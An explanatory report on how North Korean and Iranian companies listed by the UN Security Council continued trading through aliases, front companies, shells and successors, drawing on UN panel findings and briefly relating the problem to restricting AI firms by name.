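# How companies listed by the UN Security Council continue under new names and front companies, and what this means for naming AI firms

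## What does it mean when the Security Council lists a company?

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state. Some apply to a whole country, such as an arms embargo. Others apply to particular people, companies and ships, whose names the Council or one of its committees puts on a published list. Diplomats call this designation, or listing. Two such lists concern the nuclear and missile programmes of North Korea and Iran, and both include many trading companies, banks and shipping firms.

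A listing identifies a company mainly by name, and companies can change their names. Investigators working for the Council found that North Korean and Iranian companies did this for years, or had other companies carry on their business. An international agreement that restricted particular AI developers or sellers of computing power by name would face the same problem.

### How a name gets onto the list

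The Council can list a company by naming it in a resolution, or one of its committees can add the company to a list. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). The 1718 Committee keeps the North Korea list and the 1737 Committee keeps the Iran list. Each committee takes its number from the resolution that created it. All fifteen Council members sit on both committees, which decide by consensus, so a single member can block a committee listing, even though a resolution can pass despite objections from several elected members.

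The Council itself added nearly every name on the Iran list. Of the 78 companies and other bodies in the UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)*, 75 have the same date as one of four Council resolutions. The committee added the other three, all in 2012. The North Korea committee acted earlier, making the first three company listings on its list on 24 April 2009.

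When a committee lists a company, a member state first proposes the name in writing. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* (2007) ask the state to supply, as far as it can, the company's name, aliases, acronyms, address, line of business and leadership, with an account of how the company is tied to the nuclear or missile work. The chair circulates the proposal, which is approved unless a member objects in writing within five working days (as few as two if the matter is urgent). On the North Korea committee, a member can also put a proposal on hold, normally for up to six months with a possible three-month extension, according to the *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

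The committee can list a company for working on North Korea's weapons programmes, supporting them, or acting for someone who does either. It can also list a company solely for helping others evade the sanctions, including a foreign broker that has never handled a missile part.

### What states must then do

The committees have no police or courts, so governments have to act on a listing. Their main duty is the asset freeze, which requires each state to freeze any funds and other assets a listed company has on its territory and to stop its own people and firms from providing more. According to the UN Security Council's page on the North Korea measures, assets include anything the company could use to obtain money, goods or services, such as ships. The company still owns its property but cannot lawfully draw on its accounts, sell its ships or receive payments. States must also close the offices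 of listed North Korean companies and forbid joint ventures with them. At least on paper, the freeze also covers companies that a listed company owns or that act for it.

A state can make exceptions and release money for basic expenses or a court judgment. Under the Iran rules, it can also allow payments on contracts that predate the listing. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2010) records five notifications of such payments in one year.

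Listed individuals also face a travel ban, which requires states to refuse them entry and transit. The Council's sanctions on Iran were milder at first. In 2007 a state only had to report that a listed person had crossed its border, and the Council imposed the ban later.

After a change to the Iran list, the committee's chair sends a diplomatic note to all member states and the UN posts the new version online. National authorities then pass it on. In Hong Kong, for example, the commerce bureau published an updated North Korea list on 12 May 2020, and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates the city's financial markets, sent it out in a circular the same day. Banks and exporters then check their customers, payees and consignees against the list, which they call screening.

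### One entry, field by field

The copy in that circular, the SFC's *List of individuals and entities published under section 31* (2020), has a fairly full entry for Green Pine Associated Corporation, a North Korean arms exporter. A field reads "na" where the UN has no information.

| Field | Green Pine's entry | Use in screening |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | KPe.010 (KP for North Korea, e for entity) | None; it only identifies the entry |
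| Name | Green Pine Associated Corporation | Compare with customers, payees and consignees |
| A.k.a. (also known as) | Ten names, among them Jindallae and Saeng Pil Trading Corporation | Compare in the same way |
| F.k.a. (formerly known as) | na | None here |
| Address | Three in Pyongyang, one of them care of the headquarters of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency | Compare, allowing for variant spellings |
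| Listed on | 2 May 2012 | None; it dates the listing |
| Amended on | 5 June 2017 | None; it dates the last correction |
| Other information | Reasons for the listing, a telephone number, two fax numbers and two email addresses | Compare the numbers and email addresses exactly; a person has to read the rest |

The ten aliases amount to about five distinct names. Three are versions of the Korean for "Green Pine United", and three more are one company name in Korean and in two English renderings ("Natural Resources" and "National Resources Development and Investment Corporation"). Two others are spellings of Saeng Pil. The variant spellings are still useful because screening software compares strings of letters, and Korean and Persian can be written in the Latin alphabet in more than one way.

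Matching by name also produces false positives. In 2010 two states wrote to the Iran committee about a traveller whose name resembled a listed man's, but he was a different person. To limit such errors, entries for individuals divide aliases into "good quality" and "low quality". The entry for Qasem Soleimani, who commanded the Qods Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, lists the spelling variants of his full name as good quality and "Haj Qasem" as low quality.

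Official numbers are much better identifiers, but few entries include one, and Green Pine's does not. The entry for Leader (Hong Kong) International, which arranged shipments for a listed arms dealer, gives its Hong Kong company registration number. Daedong Credit Bank's entry gives its SWIFT code, the identifier banks use in international transfers. A Hong Kong company keeps its registration number when it changes its name, so a bank that checks the number will still find it. The check fails for a newly founded company, which gets a new number.

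The Iran entries contain much less information. Of the 78, 51 have no address and 63 have no alias. Only one has the field for former names filled in, that of Fajr Industrial Group, which was once the Instrumentation Factory Plant. (The similar name "Instrumentation Factories Plant" is an alias of a different listed body.) The airline Yas Air also changed its name, but its old name, Pars Air, appears only in the free text under "other information". Software that reads only the name fields would miss Pars Air.

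### The two regimes since 2006

The Council imposed measures on North Korea in resolution 1718, adopted on 14 October 2006 after the country's first nuclear test. It strengthened them in 2009 and with further resolutions in 2013, 2016 and 2017, several of which named more people and companies. By September 2018 the list had 80 individuals and 75 entities, the latest added that March. The measures have no end date.

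The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in resolution 1737 of 23 December 2006 and added to them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. In the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and allow monitoring of it in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 of 20 July 2015 and set the earlier resolutions aside, which ended the 1737 Committee's work.

Resolution 2231 also included a procedure for restoring the old measures, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the measures would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep the relief in place. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could block that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure in August 2025. The measures came back into force on 27 September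 at 8 p.m. New York time, according to a note from the UN Secretary-General's spokesperson quoted in Iran International's *UN says reinstated Iran sanctions target 43 individuals, 78 entities* (2025). The names were those from before the deal, and the most recent amendment date among them is 17 December 2014.

Russia and China argue that the three European states had no standing to use the snapback procedure, and that all the Iran measures ended for good on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Iran agrees. The three European states, the United States and most other Council members hold that the snapback was valid and that the old resolutions bind everyone again. UN officials have acted on this second view and put the names back on the consolidated list. But the sanctions committee cannot work without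 consensus. In September 2026 it had no chair and no functioning panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A listed Iranian company can now expect a freeze on money it holds in a state that accepts the restoration, but quite possibly not in a state that rejects it.

### The panels of experts

Most of what the public knows about evasion under these two regimes comes from two small panels of investigators. The Council created the North Korea panel in June 2009 and renewed its mandate every year until 30 April 2024. The Iran panel began work in 2010 and stopped after the nuclear deal. Vetoes ended the first panel and blocked the revival of the second. Russia and China cast the latest vetoes on 17 September 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

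The North Korea panel had eight members in 2018, each with a specialism such as missile technology, finance, customs or maritime transport. One came from each of the Council's five permanent members, and the other three came from Japan, South Korea and South Africa. The Secretary-General appointed the Iran panel's experts. Each panel worked under the direction of its committee.

A typical case began when a state seized something. In November 2010, one government told the Iran committee that it had found 13 containers of arms, reportedly from Iran, on one of its wharfs. The committee recommended that the government keep the arms and encouraged it to let the panel inspect them. The panel planned a visit, which required the government's agreement. Panels collected evidence from states, UN bodies and others, worked out who had sent what to whom, and reported to the Council with recommendations.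 These could include new names for the list, but a panel could not list anyone itself. It also could not compel anyone to answer, so its experts mostly saw what governments chose to show them. Its reports are therefore strong evidence that the evasion they describe took place, but they don't reliably show how much there was.

### Alias, front, shell, successor

The panels described several ways a company can keep operating after the Council lists it. An invented firm, Larkfield Pumps, can serve as an example. It buys vacuum pumps for a weapons programme, and the Council has just listed it.

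If Larkfield Pumps starts signing its orders "Northgate Engineering" but remains the same legal person, with the same staff and debts, the new name is an *alias*. If the company formally re-registers as Northgate Engineering, "Larkfield Pumps" becomes its former name. In either case, the committee can add a line to the existing entry.

Next, Larkfield has a farm machinery dealer abroad order the pumps in the dealer's own name. The dealer may have real customers and a real warehouse, but in this transaction it is a *front company*, acting for Larkfield without the manufacturer's knowledge. Larkfield also needs somewhere to keep its money, so an associate registers a *shell company*, which has no staff and no trade, only a bank account. Unlike a front, which has to look convincing to a supplier, a shell needs little more than its registration papers.

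Finally, Larkfield stops buying pumps, and a sister firm under the same ministry takes over the contracts and some of the staff. The sister firm, which may have existed for years, is a *successor company*. It need not conceal its role or belong to Larkfield, and every document it signs may be truthful. Adding an alias to Larkfield's entry would not cover the successor, the front or the shell, because each is a different company from Larkfield.

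Real entries do not always make clear whether a name belongs to a separate company or is just an alias. The Iran list describes Electro Sanam Company as a front for the organisation that runs Iran's missile industry. Sabalan Company, Sahand Aluminum Parts Industrial Company and Tiz Pars have separate entries, but each is described as a "cover name" for the same missile maker, Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, and placed on the same Tehran highway. They may have been registered companies or just names on letterheads. On the North Korea list, Korea Kumryong Trading Corporation has its own entry but is described there as an alias of the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), the country's main arms dealer.

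Green Pine is the clearest case of a successor. The Security Council committee listed KOMID in April 2009 and Green Pine three years later. In its summary of reasons for listing Green Pine, the UN Security Council states that the company had "taken over many of the activities" of KOMID and was responsible for about half of North Korea's arms exports.

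## What did the panel find about listed North Korean arms and procurement companies?

The 1718 Committee listed its first three companies on 24 April 2009: KOMID, Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, and Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled payments for KOMID's arms sales. It listed five more entities on 16 July, including Namchongang Trading Corporation, which bought equipment for the nuclear programme. These eight were the only entities on the list until May 2012.

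The UN Panel of Experts finished its first annual report, *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2010), ten months after the July listings. The panel wrote that North Korea had "quickly moved to substitute other companies" for the listed ones. It had already identified the most important substitute, Green Pine.

### KOMID and Green Pine

The panel wrote in May 2010 that Green Pine had replaced KOMID and accounted for about half of North Korea's arms exports. An army intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, controlled Green Pine. The panel also reported that the company used the name Paeksan Associated Corporation.

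The United States sanctioned Green Pine in August 2010, and the European Union did the same in December. The 1718 Committee listed it on 2 May 2012, almost two years after the panel's report and just over three years after KOMID's listing. The panel gave no date for the takeover, so Green Pine acted as a replacement for somewhere between two and three years before the UN listed it.

The committee announced the listing in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Committee Determines Entities, Goods Subject to Measures Imposed* (2012). Its main reasons were that the company had taken over from KOMID and accounted for half of North Korea's arms exports. The panel had reported both two years earlier. The figure of one half is probably one government's estimate, since the panel gave no source for it and the committee repeated it in nearly the same words.

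KOMID kept trading, so "replaced" was also too strong a word. According to the UN Panel of Experts' 2017 report, circulated as *Note by the President of the Security Council*, a member state told the panel that Beijing New Technology Trading Company was a KOMID front. Two of the front's directors had links to shipments that states had intercepted on the way to Eritrea. One owned Beijing Chengxing, which took part in an arms-related shipment in 2016. The other was the legal representative of Guangcaiweixing, which shipped a cargo, reported to the committee in 2012, that included machine tools. Both of those companies also advertised North Korean coal, so an arms shipper could look like an ordinary minerals dealer.

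KOMID's entry on the UN list has changed much less than its business. In January 2020, the copy of the UN listings in the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2017/1509* (2017) gave KOMID four other names: Changgwang Sinyong Corporation, External Technology General Corporation, a longer version of the main name, and the acronym. It listed all four as aliases and had no column for former names. Changgwang Sinyong is clearly more than a spelling variant, but the entry doesn't show whether KOMID once traded under that name or used it alongside the main one.

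These are the same four aliases that KOMID had in 2011. That year the panel gave the committee a table of twelve further names that states had connected with KOMID, in the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011). The panel warned that some of them might be affiliates or intermediaries. It was right to, since the twelve included Green Pine itself and Heungjin Trading, which the committee listed as separate companies a year later. (The committee's reasons for listing Heungjin were that KOMID used it for trading, and that it had served to buy a digital controller with applications in missile design.)

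The panel first reported another of the twelve, Changgwang Trading Corporation, in 2010, but the 2020 copy still did not include it among KOMID's aliases. The panel later found a Beijing branch of Korea Changgwang Trading Corporation in China's official business registry.

### Tanchon and the banks that stood in for it

Tanchon's work moved to banks that already existed. One was Amroggang Development Bank, which was set up in 2006, three years before Tanchon was listed, and was managed by Tanchon officials. In 2010 the UN Panel of Experts reported that Amroggang had routed forbidden payments for KOMID through its correspondent accounts, which a bank holds with foreign banks to make payments abroad. Some of the payments reportedly concerned missile deals with Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, the listed Iranian missile maker.

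The panel's source for the Iranian deals was a US Treasury statement of October 2009, so the United States had publicly identified Amroggang within six months of Tanchon's listing. The committee listed Amroggang in May 2012, on the same day as Green Pine.

A third bank, Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, stayed off the list for longer. The panel wrote in 2010 that the bank had repeatedly acted for Tanchon, KOMID and two other listed companies, and had handled several transactions worth millions of dollars between KOMID and Myanmar. The Security Council listed Kwangson almost six years later, on 2 March 2016. The bank guaranteed or financed sales by a Chinese trading company, Dandong Hongxiang, from December 2009 until at least September 2015, according to a US court document that the panel cited in 2017.

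Tanchon itself remained active. In March 2016 the Council also listed two of its representatives in Vietnam. The Vietnamese government replied that one was a third secretary at the North Korean embassy in Hanoi, the other worked on the embassy's staff, and both had left the country. It also said that it had never authorised a Tanchon branch and could find no information about the bank. The listing and Vietnam's reply can both be accurate, because a bank can do business through a diplomat without opening an office that a regulator could close.

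### Namchongang's other names

Namchongang belongs to North Korea's General Bureau of Atomic Energy. The Security Council listed it partly over aluminium tubes suitable for enriching uranium and Japanese vacuum pumps found at a North Korean nuclear facility. Ten months after the listing, the panel was looking into the company's activities in Myanmar.

The panel's later findings are mostly about one man, Kang Mun Kil, and the companies he represented in China. One of them, Namhung Trading Corporation, opened a registered office in Beijing in October 2005, almost four years before the Council listed Namchongang. The Council did not record Namhung as an alias of Namchongang until March 2016, when it also listed Kang. Anyone who checked names against the UN list would have missed Namhung for more than six years after Namchongang's listing.

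China revoked the Beijing office's licence in October 2012 and a Dandong office's in April 2015. The panel noted that commercial websites still showed both offices as active, with Kang as their representative. This is weak evidence, since old advertisements can stay online for years after a business closes. The panel relied on such pages in several of its Chinese cases, and its findings are much stronger where it also used official registries, letterheads or customs records.

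Kang's other company, Taeryonggang Trading Corporation in Dalian, is one of those stronger cases. Chinese newspapers had published his position there in August 2013. South Korea listed the company in December 2016 as an alias of Namchongang. The panel then compared the two firms' letterheads and found the same telephone and fax numbers. In a report that the committee received on 30 January 2017, the panel asked it to add the name. The committee did so on 5 June, only about four months after receiving the request but nearly four years after the newspapers published Kang's position.

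Namhung also advertised from the registered address of Korea Sobaeksu United Corporation, so it seems to have taken over that company's office. The European Union had listed Sobaeksu in 2010 for acquiring sensitive equipment. Sobaeksu's director had the same name as the listed director of Namchongang, Yun Ho-jin, and the head of its Dandong branch had the same name as a representative of Changgwang Trading. From this the panel inferred possible links between Sobaeksu, Namchongang and KOMID. Its caution was sensible, because two people can share a Korean name.

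### How Green Pine's entry grew

The UN Panel of Experts' 2011 table had fifteen names for Green Pine. When the committee created Green Pine's entry in 2012, it used one as the main name and eight as the entry's only aliases, with one difference in spelling. It left out the other six.

The committee changed the entry once, on 5 June 2017, in the same decision that corrected Namchongang's entry. The amended text in the UN Security Council's *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends Two Entries on Its Sanctions List* (2017) adds two aliases.

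| Name | When the panel reported it | When the committee added it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight names, among them Jindallae and Natural Resources Development and Investment Corporation | 2011 | 2 May 2012 |
| Saeng Pil Trading Corporation | 2011, as "Saeng Pil Trading Company" | 5 June 2017 |
| National Resources Development and Investment Corporation | 2017 | 5 June 2017 |
| Paeksan Associated Corporation | 2010 | Not in the 2017 entry |
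| Greenpine International (in two spellings), General Precious Metal Complex, Myong Dae Co. | 2011 | Not in the 2017 entry |

The spelling on the company's own brochure, "Saeng Pil", therefore took six years to reach the list. The list had included a different spelling, "Saeingp'il Company", since 2012, but a bank clerk in Cairo with a letter from Saeng Pil Trading Corporation might well not have connected the two. The panel connected them by comparing the brochure with a letter from Green Pine's president, which had the same address, telephone number and fax number.

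The amendment also added new street addresses and the entry's first telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses. These contact details are probably more useful than another spelling of the company's name, since a company can easily invent a name but has to tell its customers if it changes its telephone number.

Greenpine International was a more serious omission. In 2017 the UN Panel of Experts reported that Greenpine International Corporation Ltd. was registered as active in Hong Kong. Its director, Kim Song Il, also ran two Beijing companies in which Greenpine International was a major shareholder. US authorities had arrested and indicted Kim for trying to buy controlled military goods, including night-vision goggles, and his signature on the plea agreement matched the one on the Hong Kong company's papers.

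According to customs records, one of Kim's Beijing companies had sent boat engines and radar systems to Angola, which Green Pine had supplied with naval patrol boats. The panel concluded that Kim worked at Green Pine's direction and that his companies were its fronts. The committee had known the name Greenpine International since 2011, but it was still missing from the entry in the Hong Kong regulator's circular of May 2020.

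### Listed names that stayed in business

Adding a name to the list did not always stop a company from using it. Green Pine's 2012 entry included the name "Chosun Chawo'n Kaebal T'uja Hoesa", Korean for Natural Resources Development and Investment Corporation. The panel found an office registered in Beijing under a Chinese name that, read as Korean, is the same name. The office was still active in the registry, with a licence valid until May 2031. China investigated and told the panel that the office's relationship to Green Pine was unknown.

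Ku'mhaeryong, another alias from 2012, has the same name in Chinese characters as King Helong, a group of trading companies in Beijing, Dandong and Hong Kong. The chief executive of the Beijing company, Choe Kwang Hyok, was a former legal representative of Green Pine, and the company's office was in the same building as Green Pine's had been. Together, these links are hard to explain as coincidence. The panel had weaker evidence against Korea Unsong Trading Corporation. It relied largely on the fact that the company's chief representative in Beijing had also once been a legal representative of Green Pine.

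The Natural Resources company operated openly after it was listed. In August 2012, three months after the listing, it set up a joint venture with a firm in the British Virgin Islands to attract foreign money for a North Korean mine. An Australian company announced in March 2013 that it would buy into the project, but withdrew in September 2014 after the Australian Securities Exchange intervened, before any mining had taken place. In 2015 the Natural Resources company exhibited at both trade fairs in Pyongyang.

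Outside China, North Korean diplomats did much of the work. Kim Hyok Chan, a diplomat in Angola, was also Green Pine's representative there. Between 2014 and 2016 he and a colleague travelled to Sri Lanka three times to discuss building ships, and they reportedly met the state minister of defence about naval patrol vessels. In December 2013, Saeng Pil authorised An Jong Hyuk, a diplomat in Egypt, to sign contracts and do banking on its behalf. North Korea did not tell the host states that these embassy officials also worked for the companies. The panel had noted this practice before.

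### Glocom

The most elaborate network in the 2017 report sold military radios. In 2016 a state intercepted military equipment on its way from North Korea to Eritrea, the same shipment that had led the panel to Beijing Chengxing. The panel traced the equipment to Glocom, a Malaysian brand of radios for armies and paramilitary forces. Glocom advertised a presence in more than ten countries. According to its website, it had exhibited at three arms fairs in the region since 2006.

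Glocom was not a registered company, and the panel found no trace of it at the address it gave. Two real Malaysian companies acted for it. International Golden Services was its contact point, and International Global Systems had registered its website. The Pyongyang office of Pan Systems operated through these two companies. A Singapore company, also called Pan Systems, sold information technology.

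Several details revealed Glocom's link to the Pyongyang office. An invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers had the office's address on it, Glocom's stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN", and someone had blurred or blacked out Korean characters in its catalogue. Glocom's director, Pyon Won Gun, was a North Korean who also worked for the Pyongyang office.

The network bought ordinary electronic parts, mostly from suppliers in mainland China and Hong Kong, and had them sent to Beijing or Dandong. North Korea assembled them into tactical radios, which were very profitable. One model sold for around $8,000 with accessories and contained five circuit cards worth about $15 in total, though the radio had other production costs, so the real margin was smaller than these figures suggest. The network had bank accounts in China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the Middle East, according to the Council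 on Foreign Relations' *Malaysia's Front Office Role Enabling North Korean WMD Procurement*.

The panel and the director of Pan Systems in Singapore disagreed about what he knew. He said he had begun trading with North Korea in 1996 and had later let a North Korean, Ryang Su Nyo, open an unofficial representative office in Pyongyang. He said that for the past ten years he had known nothing about what she did there. *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says*, a Reuters article published by Arab News, gives a similar account from the Singapore side, that the North Koreans used the Pan Systems name to look foreign but ran everything themselves.

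The panel had evidence of more contact than that. Ryang had visited Singapore seven times between 2014 and 2016 and met the director there, although he said her trips were for medical matters. The network's representative in Malaysia had made 58 trips to Singapore since 2012, and according to the panel, the director had made sure the representative would attend the firm's annual staff dinner.

The panel had information that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the agency that controlled Green Pine, also operated Pan Systems in Pyongyang. The Council had listed the bureau in March 2016. Pan Systems also regularly received money from KOMID, which had been under an asset freeze for seven years. The panel therefore asked the committee to list the Pyongyang office, with Wonbang Trading Co. as an alias. It also asked Malaysia whether it would freeze the assets of the two Malaysian companies and expel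 the network's representative. Malaysia had not answered by the time the panel reported.

38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017) points out that Pan Systems had already appeared in the panel's 2016 report and that South Korea had sanctioned it.

In 2019 the UN Panel of Experts reported that Glocom was still operating globally despite the panel's earlier findings. The bureau was also still moving money abroad, from closed accounts at European Union banks to accounts in Asia. Glocom was well placed to survive because it was a brand without a company behind it. Even if Malaysia closed both of the firms that had acted for Glocom, the designs, the suppliers and the staff in Pyongyang would remain.

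### What changed and what stayed the same

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| KOMID to Green Pine | The firm doing much of the work | The arms trade and the North Korean state behind it |
| Tanchon to Amroggang | The bank making the payments | Tanchon's officials as managers, and KOMID as a client |
| Namchongang to Namhung and Taeryonggang | The name, and the registered offices in China | Kang Mun Kil; in Taeryonggang's case also the telephone and fax numbers |
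| Green Pine to Saeng Pil | The name | Address, telephone and fax numbers, and naval products |
| Green Pine to Greenpine International | The legal person and its country | Marine equipment for Angola, and most of the name |
| Pan Systems Pyongyang to Glocom | The name and the apparent country | The staff and the intelligence bureau in charge |

Adding an alias to an existing entry could cover Saeng Pil. It could also cover Namhung and Taeryonggang if they were only other names for Namchongang. Green Pine and Amroggang were successors, so they needed their own listings. Glocom was a brand that owned nothing a state could freeze, so action was needed against the Pyongyang office and the companies in Malaysia.

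The people behind a listed company were often the best lead for tracing it. In 2017 the UN Panel of Experts wrote that the networks centred on a limited number of individuals, and it urged states to keep records on the directors of listed companies. But people can also be hard to identify. The name Choe Chan Il was recorded for the director of Heungjin's office in Dandong, the director of an office in Dalian with almost the same name as KOMID, and the first secretary at the North Korean embassy in Beijing. The name is uncommon and the Chinese characters match exactly, but the panel could say only that the three might be the same man.

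## What did the panel find about listed Iranian companies?

The UN Panel of Experts on Iran sanctions started work in November 2010, about six months before its first annual report was due. In its *Final Report* of 2011, the panel wrote that front companies are easy to set up, hard to trace and mostly operate in third countries. Iran often created a front for one purpose, and clerical mistakes exposed a few of them. The panel warned that officials who check an export only against lists of controlled goods and sanctioned companies can miss an illegal purchase, because neither list shows who the real buyer is.

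### The wire mesh case

The panel's example was a shipment of three crates of phosphor bronze wire mesh, which arrived at Seoul's airport on 8 December 2010 on their way from Tianjin in China to Istanbul. South Korean authorities, acting on intelligence, held the crates and asked China and Turkey about the buyer. On 20 December they opened the crates and found 288 rolls, each about 23 centimetres wide and on average 30 metres long, for a total of more than eight kilometres of mesh.

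The UN Panel of Experts inspected the rolls of mesh in April 2011. Such mesh can be used in distillation columns, and the panel thought this type was most likely for distilling water. That suggested it was for producing heavy water, which Iran needed for a reactor it was building at Arak. The consignee was an Iranian, and investigators traced the order to an Iranian company, Pentane Chemistry Industries. A single Iranian national ran the front company, in a country the panel did not name.

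Pentane was not on the UN list, and the panel agreed with South Korea that the mesh was not on the international lists of controlled goods. A customs officer could therefore have checked both the company and the mesh correctly and let the crates through. But the panel concluded that with further work the mesh could contribute to activities the Council had banned. It also cautioned that one reported nuclear case was not enough to show how Iran generally bought what it needed.

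### Shahid Hemmat's cover names

Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group makes Iran's liquid-fuelled missiles. The Security Council listed it on 23 December 2006, in the first resolution that imposed sanctions on Iran. The group also bought goods under the names Sabalan, SAPICO (Sahand Aluminum Parts Industrial Company) and Tiz Pars, which the Council did not list until 9 June 2010. For almost three and a half years, a supplier who checked the Council's list for any of these three names would not have found it.

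According to the UN Security Council, Tiz Pars tried to buy a laser welding and cutting machine for Shahid Hemmat between April and July 2007. The machine could have contributed materially to the missile programme. The attempt began about four months after the Council listed Shahid Hemmat and ended almost three years before it listed Tiz Pars. The entry doesn't record whether a supplier refused the order or a government stopped it.

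The Council could have listed the three cover names in March 2008, when it listed four companies as fronts for the Aerospace Industries Organization, the state body above Shahid Hemmat, but it left all three out. The entries don't show when any government first learned of the laser order, so the investigation may have caused as much of the delay as the diplomacy did.

They also don't show when Shahid Hemmat began to use the names. The name Tiz Pars may be older than the sanctions. The case is good evidence that a listed manufacturer could keep ordering under an unlisted name, but it doesn't show that Shahid Hemmat invented the name for that purpose. Many arms makers have trading names for ordinary commercial reasons.

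The Council never added the three cover names to Shahid Hemmat's own entry, which still has no aliases. This makes little difference to screening software, which will find Tiz Pars either way. It matters more to an investigator who starts from Shahid Hemmat to look for its cover names, because only the other three entries show the connection.

### Pars Air, Yas Air and Pouya Air

Pars Aviation Services Company maintained aircraft for the air force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Council listed it on 24 March 2007. The company also owned an airline, Pars Air, which later changed its name to Yas Air.

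In March 2011, at Diyarbakir airport, Turkish authorities searched a Yas Air cargo plane on its way from Iran to Syria. According to the shipping documents, the 19 crates on board contained car parts, but the authorities found 60 assault rifles, 14 machine guns, almost 8,000 rounds of ammunition and more than 1,800 mortar shells.

The UN Panel of Experts then found in a commercial aircraft database that two of Yas Air's four cargo planes had come from the Revolutionary Guards, and one government independently told the panel that the airline was a Guards company. The panel wrote only that Yas Air "appears" to be one, because it had not yet inspected the cargo. It inspected the cargo in November 2011 and concluded in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012) that the shipment violated the ban on Iranian arms exports.

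The panel's summary recommends listing two entities involved in that year's arms cases. The Express Tribune's *UN publishes report on Iran arms trade with Syria* gives three: Yas Air, SAD Import Export Company, and a chemicals group. The committee listed the first two on 20 December 2012. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council 1737 Committee Adds New Entries to Consolidated List of Individuals* (2012), it listed Yas Air because the company was Pars Air under a new name and had helped its listed parent break the arms ban.

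The European Union and the United States had acted sooner, according to Iran Watch's *Yas Air* (2012), a page on a website that tracks suppliers to Iran's weapons programmes. The US sanctions list has since changed the airline's main name again, as OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* shows. (OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, is the part of the US Treasury that keeps the list.)

| Date | Event | Name in the record |
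|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2007 | The Security Council lists the parent company | Pars Aviation Services Company |
| March 2011 | Turkey seizes the arms | Yas Air |
| 1 December 2011 | The European Union lists the airline | Yas Air |
| 27 March 2012 | The United States lists it | Yas Air |
| 20 December 2012 | The 1737 Committee lists it | Yas Air, "the new name for Pars Air" |
| 20 March 2026 | Date of a later version of the US list | Pouya Air, with Yas Air as an alias |

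These records don't give a date for either name change. Pars Air had become Yas Air by March 2011, when Turkey reported the seizure. The name Pouya Air entered the US record after March 2012. The first change cannot have been a response to a listing of the airline, because nobody had listed it yet. But it dropped a name that the airline shared with its listed parent, which may have been the reason. The second change could have been a response to the three listings of 2011 and 2012, but these dates don't show whether it was.

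The US entry is much more useful to a bank than the UN one. OFAC lists Pouya Air as the main name, with five other names as aliases, and gives the company's registration number, national identification number, website and email address. The UN Security Council's list of September 2025 mentions Pars Air only in the free text of the entry and does not include Pouya Air. A freight agent who took a booking from Pouya Air and screened it against the UN list would find no match. The address might help, since both lists place the airline next to Terminal 6 at Tehran's Mehrabad airport, but someone would have to read the entry to notice.

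OFAC also differs from the UN in treating Pars Aviation Services as another name for Yas Air. If that is right, the Council had already listed the airline in 2007 under the Pars name. The UN entry describes Pars as a separate company that owned the airline. In that case, the asset freeze on Pars also covered Yas Air for as long as Pars owned it. Either way, states probably had grounds to freeze Yas Air's assets before December 2012, although the UN had not yet listed it by that name.

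### Valves for the Arak reactor

Pentane, the company behind the wire mesh, was also involved in a much larger purchase. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2013) describes an effort to buy 1,767 valves for Modern Industries Technique Company (MITEC), which was responsible for designing and building the Arak reactor. The effort began in 2007 and continued into 2011, after the Council had listed MITEC on 9 June 2010. About two-thirds of the valves (1,163) reportedly reached MITEC, but the panel didn't say how many arrived after the listing.

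MITEC sent its specifications to Pentane rather than approaching the manufacturers itself, and an Iranian agent oversaw the buying in Germany. When German officials began to examine such exports more closely, the agent had some of the valves made in another country. The network also used front companies in third countries and false documents about who would use the valves. At least three layers therefore separated the listed company from the factory.

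The panel was surer of this case than of any other nuclear or missile purchase in the report. It had obtained a document from MITEC to Pentane with detailed specifications for the valves. The design of 856 of the valves also suited a heavy water reactor. Some of their parts, for example, had to meet an engineering standard for nuclear power stations. The panel concluded that Iran had violated its obligations and recommended that the Council and the committee list Pentane.

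The UN Security Council's list of September 2025 does not include Pentane, either as an entry or as an alias of MITEC. The committee amended MITEC's entry in December 2014, a year and a half after the panel's recommendation. The entry now gives several variants of the name "Rahkar" as aliases, none of which would help a supplier connect an order from Pentane to MITEC.

### The fronts that the committee did list

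The committee was more receptive when the case involved arms. In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts recommended listing Behineh Trading Company, which had sent the 13 containers of ammunition that Nigeria found in Lagos. The company's name was on the bill of lading, which records who sent a cargo, and Iran's foreign minister had acknowledged that the arms came from Iran. Israel told the panel that Behineh was a front for the Revolutionary Guards and had been responsible for another arms shipment, which the Israeli navy intercepted in November 2009.

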